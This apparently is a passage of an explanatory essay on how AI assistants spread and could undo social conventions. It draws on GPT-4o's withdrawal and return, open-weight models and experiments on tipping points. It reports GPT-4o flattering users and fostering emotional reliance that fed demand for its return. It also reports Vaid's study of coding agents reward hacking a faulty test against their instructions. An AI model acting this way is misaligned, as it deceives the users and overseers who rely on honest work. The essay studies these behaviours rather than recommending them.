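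The newer Kimi K3 still called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on July 17, 2026, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. Three days later it no longer did, apparently because Moonshot had fixed the problem. Developers can easily spot a wrong name because they know the right one. They have no such check for a date order or a turn of phrase, so a model could pass on such habits unnoticed.

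There is much less evidence about phrases. The same post on Kimi K3 counts a few hand-picked expressions in tests where a model could gain something by lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an opening such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 did so in 12%, which rose to 42% when a one-line instruction told it that it was Claude. The same instruction raised GLM's use of "I appreciate" from 11% to 61% of its responses, though Claude used that phrase in only 1%.

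GLM had apparently learned an exaggerated impression of Claude that a one-sentence instruction could bring out. The same instruction barely changed Kimi K3's style. If other models can do what GLM did, competitors could still imitate a retired model's manner, though with distortions.

### Copies of the model itself

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them for anyone to download, and developers cannot recall these open-weight models.

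The developer can take down its download page, but this does not delete other people's copies. A copy can run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Its owner can also train it further and share the result under another name. The developer may also be unable to withdraw permission, since common open licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights irrevocably. For the survey of 190 models, the researchers ran ten open-weight models themselves because they could not find a hosting company that offered them without hidden instructions.

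A developer that wants to correct an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Many probably would switch, because most people use whatever model their app provides. Removing the old model from a few popular apps could end most of its influence, even if thousands of copies remained.

If the developer holds the only copy of a model, it can delete it or keep it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its answers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

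Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying users can still talk to it, so it can still influence people directly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make its other past models publicly available again at some point.

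Stored weights do not influence anyone, but keeping them makes a retirement reversible and lets researchers check what an old model did. Lee's study of Korean abstracts, for example, depended on asking GPT-4o-mini to write some. OpenAI will shut that model down on January 14, and most outsiders will then be unable to repeat the test.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting a model's retirement. OpenAI released it in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

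Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying customers could keep GPT-4o. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He also said that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o for a second time, and it then did so. OpenAI said it had restored the model after the first withdrawal because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

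Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. If it had several times as many, the estimate would be too low by the same factor. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. As campaigners pointed out, ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to select the old model by hand, and free users could not select it at all.

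### How demand can undo a correction

The August withdrawal of GPT-4o was partly a correction. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Some of the people who demanded GPT-4o back were emotionally attached to it, and if the model had created that attachment, its influence on users helped to reverse the correction.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings, which favoured gratifying answers. The more the model pleased people, the more they used it and the more likely they were to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon took the campaign as a sign that the model was unsafe. This process only requires changed people to influence the developer's decision, whereas the training loop described earlier requires a new model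 to learn from them.

A simpler explanation is that people liked GPT-4o and objected to losing it, as viewers do when a network cancels a series. In that case, the model satisfied a preference its users already had. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign new users to a warm model or a more reserved one for several months, then let everyone choose. If the first group chose the warm model much more often than the second, using it would have created some of the demand.

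An earlier correction to GPT-4o met no comparable resistance. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI reversed it after a few days. Users had little time to get used to the new behaviour, whereas by August they had been using GPT-4o for over a year. The update was also plainly faulty, so the timing may not explain the difference.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT by about six months. OpenAI says the feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. Some of GPT-4o's manner therefore returned in its successors at users' request. This may have made the second withdrawal easier, although the automatic switching to newer models had probably reduced demand as well.

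Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to preserve GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API and using the original to train them. Since OpenAI never released the weights, a version that relies on the API will stop working when OpenAI ends that access. A different model trained to imitate GPT-4o could keep running indefinitely, though GLM's impression of Claude suggests that the imitation might be exaggerated.

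The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In July, an alliance led by an Austrian digital-rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI has not replied. If it published the weights, it could never withdraw the model again, even if someone found a serious new fault.

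### What the protest measures

By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, while a separate petition to release its weights had 472 signatures. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices two weeks after the withdrawal. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, but they came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each.

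Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by content. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it. The checks on this sorting are incomplete, but an earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), also found signs of attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Both studies cover people who chose to post about GPT-4o, so neither shows how common attachment was among its users.

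Attachment to a product is different from a convention. A person who misses GPT-4o's warmth would presumably miss it just as much if nobody else had used the model. Other users had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around them, and these routines are closer to the private habits O'Connor describes.

Protest is a particularly poor guide to conventions because people protest what a retirement takes from them. In the day-first country, people could keep writing the day first without the assistant, so they might hardly notice its withdrawal, even if it had changed how nearly all of them wrote dates.

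## How a settled convention can be overturned

In the day-first country, nobody gains by being the only one to go back to writing the month first, but the country as a whole could still go back. People sometimes slip and use the old order, and enough slips at once could revive it. A determined group could keep using the old order until others joined, or the whole country could agree to switch on one day. A developer that has corrected its assistant can do much more to help any of these happen than one that has retired it.

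### Drift

Suppose the month-first order is somewhat better. Two people who both use it gain 3 points each, two who both write the day first gain 2, and two who differ gain nothing. If a share *p* of the others write the month first, a person can expect 3*p* from doing the same and 2(1 − *p*) from writing the day first. The old order is the better choice when

3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.4

While everyone writes the day first, *p* is 0 and nobody has a reason to change. But suppose each person has a 5% chance in every round of writing the month first by mistake. In an office of ten, at least four people will make this mistake in the same round about once in a thousand rounds. If four do, the other six each see four of their nine colleagues (44%) using the old order, so they switch in the next round, and the rest soon follow.

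In a group of 100, at least 40 people would have to slip at once. The chance of that is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ per round. Even at one round per second, the group would probably wait far longer than the age of the universe.

Mistakes can also switch a group back, but less easily. For the office of ten to leave the month-first order, at least six people would have to make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 360,000 rounds. Over a very long time, the office would therefore write the month first nearly always, whichever order it started with. Economists call the month-first state stochastically stable because the group spends almost all its time there when mistakes are rare.

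Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, worked out which state this is for games with two options. In large populations, continuing mistakes favour the risk-dominant option, the one a person would pick if others were equally likely to choose either. Here that is putting the month first, which has an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for putting the day first.

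The risk-dominant option is not always the best one for everyone. If readers could always understand a day-first date, writing one might have a payoff of 2 whatever other people did. People would then return to writing the month first only if more than two thirds of the others did so. Drift would favour the day-first order the assistant had seeded, even though everyone would gain by returning to the old order together.

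The result also depends on people slipping equally often in both states. If they slipped 2% of the time under the day-first order and 10% under the month-first one, a large population would leave the month-first order more easily. Software that flagged month-first dates could have this effect by catching slips that might otherwise bring the old order back. If the two orders are equally good, drift favours neither.

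How long drift takes depends heavily on who deals with whom. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely decides the outcome when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, but that drift may well decide it when people deal only with a few neighbours.

Suppose 100 people form a ring, and each writes only to the two people beside them. If two neighbours slip in the same round and write the month first, each now has one month-first correspondent out of two. That 50% is above the 40% they need, so both have a reason to continue. The person on either side of the pair is in the same position and joins them, and the old order spreads around the ring. A given pair slips together once in 400 rounds on average, and the ring has 100 pairs, so this should happen about every four rounds. A larger ring has more pairs, so the first joint slip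 should come sooner.

Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found that a better practice spreads quickly through any network, however large, if people initially err at least 5% of the time and the new practice is over 83% better than the old one. For example, suppose people reconsider once a week which of two communication technologies to use, the new one is twice as good, and they initially err 10% of the time. The new technology should be in wide use within seven months.

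In the date example, the old order's payoff is only 50% higher (3 compared with 2), so this guarantee applies only in very sparse networks, such as the ring. The old order could still spread quickly in some other networks where people's contacts overlap. But in a random network, where contacts mostly don't overlap, the time it takes to spread can grow exponentially with the number of people.

Drift is therefore most likely to undo a seeded convention that is clearly worse than the old one and that people use with a few regular contacts. It is unlikely to reverse a change in a country's date order, because the two orders are about equally good and people exchange dates with banks, employers and strangers.

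### A committed minority

People who deliberately keep to the old order can overturn a settled convention without a lucky run of mistakes. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many such people it takes. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know the group's size.

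Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. They ran the groups in five pairs. In each pair, the confederates were a minority of less than 25% in one group and at least 25% in the other.

In the five groups with the smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the last round. In the five with the larger minorities, between 72% and 100% had adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

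The confederates can succeed with less than half the group, even though the new name is no better than the old one, because people judge from a limited number of recent meetings. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, each person remembers about 12 meetings and picks the name that would have worked best in them. If 25% of the group are confederates, a person has about a 1.4% chance of finding that most of their last 12 partners used the new name. With 15%, the chance is about 0.07%. With enough confederates, the people who switch this way set off a cascade like the one in Granovetter's crowd.

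Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the necessary share rises as memories get longer, although it stays well below half. The participants had only recently learned the old name and had no attachment to it, whereas people in the day-first country may have years of habit. The confederates took part until the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would have survived without them, though it presumably would have in the groups where everyone had adopted it.

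The share a particular population needs to overturn a convention may be predictable. Shymanski and colleagues cite a laboratory study, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, as evidence that researchers can work out a population's tipping point from its measurable features.

In simulations, Shymanski and colleagues found that a minority that stayed in one place needed to be about 25% of the population to overturn a convention, but only about a tenth of that if its members moved around even a little. Moving let them meet by chance and outnumber the majority in one neighbourhood after another. Given enough time, the minority nearly always won. The simulated people copied whatever they had recently seen most often around them. Real people have other reasons for what they do, so the drop would probably be smaller outside the simulations.

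### Populations of AI agents

AI agents that interact also form conventions, and some are much easier to overturn than others. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 or 48 agents play a similar naming game with two letters. Each group ran on a single language model. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

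The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with one model to 67%, a majority, with another. With a third model, Llama 3.1, the group abandoned one of the letters even with no committed agents.

The difference came partly from a bias that appeared only when agents interacted, so a developer who tested single agents would have missed it. Llama 3.1 agents picked the two letters about equally often on their first choice. By their third, after some successes and failures with partners, they chose one letter about 56% of the time, and the bias grew from there. The favoured letter was much harder to dislodge than the other.

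Ashery and colleagues did not intend the agents to represent people, and the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how many committed writers a country would need. The figure is relevant where agents handle much of the correspondence. If two companies' assistants exchange invoices that no person reads, their date order could be far more or far less stable than the one people use.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a practice that spread among agents and then tried to stop it. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

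Attempts to stop agents from copying an earlier cheat worked much better before it was marked as accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had marked the earlier cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

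The cheating carried over to new problems only to a limited extent. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate test, networks of 256 agents saw no cheats labeled as accepted. Cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

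The cheating was not a convention, because it passed the faulty test whatever the other agents did. Like the late parents in Haifa, the agents seem to have learned what they could get away with. But the experiments point to a remedy for groups of agents that is not available for human societies. An operator can start new agents and clear the shared record, which should remove most of what the old agents picked up.

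### Switching on an agreed date

At five in the morning on September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. Parliament had approved the change in 1963. For several hours around the switch, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads. The remaining drivers had to stop, cross to the other side and wait until five o'clock.

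No driver could have started this change alone, and neither drift nor a committed minority would have been an acceptable way to make it. If a quarter of drivers had begun keeping right to persuade the rest, they would have killed people. A common date avoids this because everyone's expectations change together. At one minute past five, each driver expected the others to keep right and knew they expected the same of him, so keeping right was safest.

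It also worked without changing which side people preferred. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Those who still preferred the left in 1967 could not sensibly act on that preference, because driving on the left in protest would have caused a crash.

An official order does not always have this effect. Ye and Zino describe foot-binding in China, which the Manchu government tried to abolish from 1665. At the start of the 20th century, the great majority of women in northern rural counties still had bound feet. Families in northern and central China began to give up the practice in the 1910s, and it was gone within about 30 years. A family that obeyed alone would have hurt its daughter's chances of marriage, and it had little reason to think others would obey. Swedish drivers, by contrast, could see the new signs and the stopped traffic, so they had every reason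 to expect other drivers to comply.

A government could set a day for returning to month-first dates, but the switch would be messier than changing which side of the road people drive on. Anyone can see which side a car is on, but someone reading a letter filed years ago would have to know whether its writer had followed the old rule or the new one. People would also be less careful, because misreading a date is rarely fatal. Spelling out the month for a year or so would remove most of the confusion.

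### A corrected model as the committed minority

A developer's model may write a large share of what people read, even though the developer cannot order a country to change a convention. If the corrected assistant writes the month first for everyone, whatever people around it do, it behaves like the confederates in Centola's groups. It could then help undo the old convention, using the same reach that let it seed that convention.

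Suppose the assistant writes 30% of the dates that people see, all of them month-first. That share would have been enough to overturn the convention in Centola's experiment. It would not be enough if everyone responded to the national average and the two orders were equally good, because people would then need to see a majority of month-first dates. If users changed a third of the assistant's dates back to day-first before sending them, only 20% of the dates that readers saw would be month-first, slightly less than the largest minority that failed in the experiment.

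The comparison is also imperfect because participants in the naming game earned money by matching a confederate, whereas nobody gains just by matching an assistant. The way the assistant writes dates affects people only by changing how they expect each other to write them. If readers can tell that the assistant wrote a letter, they may not treat its date format as evidence of how their neighbours write dates.

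In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, a minority that moved around succeeded by becoming a local majority in one place after another. An assistant that writes 30% of the dates in every office is never a local majority, so it would not get the full benefit they found. This is another reason to concentrate a weak counter-push on a few industries.

Other companies' assistants may also pull the other way, if they have learned the day-first order from current usage or simply copy their users.

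A developer that retires the assistant gives up all of this. It can still publish an apology or ask a standards body to set a date for switching, but it no longer writes any of the dates that shape people's expectations. A developer that wants to restore the old order and also withdraw the model should wait until most people have switched back before withdrawing it.

Vaid's warnings also suggest acting early, though they concern AI agents and a different kind of practice. A notice that the day-first default was a mistake would probably work better in the first months, while people were still correcting the dates, than after employers had added day-first dates to their style guides.

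### Whether this repeats the original wrong

One objection to reversing the convention is that the developer would again be changing how a country writes dates without asking anyone. The second change might be worse, because it would be deliberate and the first was an accident. The developer would also learn from it how to change other conventions.

Researchers who study tipping points share some of this worry. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to join online discussions anonymously and steer the conversation away from grievances. Ashery and colleagues warn that people could exploit tipping points for social control. A corrected assistant that quietly rewrote everyone's dates would use much the same method, even if its purpose were harmless.

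The best reply is that the developer can change the convention openly. Hidden persuaders depend on others taking them for ordinary members of the group, so exposure weakens them. Changing a convention often works better in the open, and Sweden's change would have been a disaster if the government had kept it secret. The developer could announce that its assistant had spread the day-first order by mistake, say when the default would change, and let people turn the new default off.

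Disclosure alone is not consent, though. Most people ignore notices from software companies, and many people who read the assistant's dates do not use the assistant, so they would never see the notice. The developer also has an interest in the answer, if only because a mistake is easier to admit when it is easy to fix.

A public decision would deal with more of the objection. A legislature or a standards body could hear from people who never used the assistant, including those who now prefer the day first, and it could decide to leave things as they are. A public decision need not follow the majority. Sweden's parliament went against the result of a referendum, but voters knew who had made the decision and could vote them out, which they cannot do to a developer.

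The case for a public decision is strongest when people cannot opt out individually because they have to match each other, and when a mistake would be hard to reverse. It would be absurd to hold such a process for every practice an assistant has spread. A neutral default and a visible setting are probably enough for a favourite greeting or a bullet-point style.

Even if the developer leaves the default alone, it is still choosing which values to serve, because an assistant that copies its users helps keep the day-first order in place.

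Giving people a real choice makes the correction less likely to succeed. If the assistant writes 30% of the dates people see and more than one user in six turns off the new default, the share it writes in the new format falls below 25%. A developer that offers the choice honestly must therefore accept that the country may keep writing the day first.
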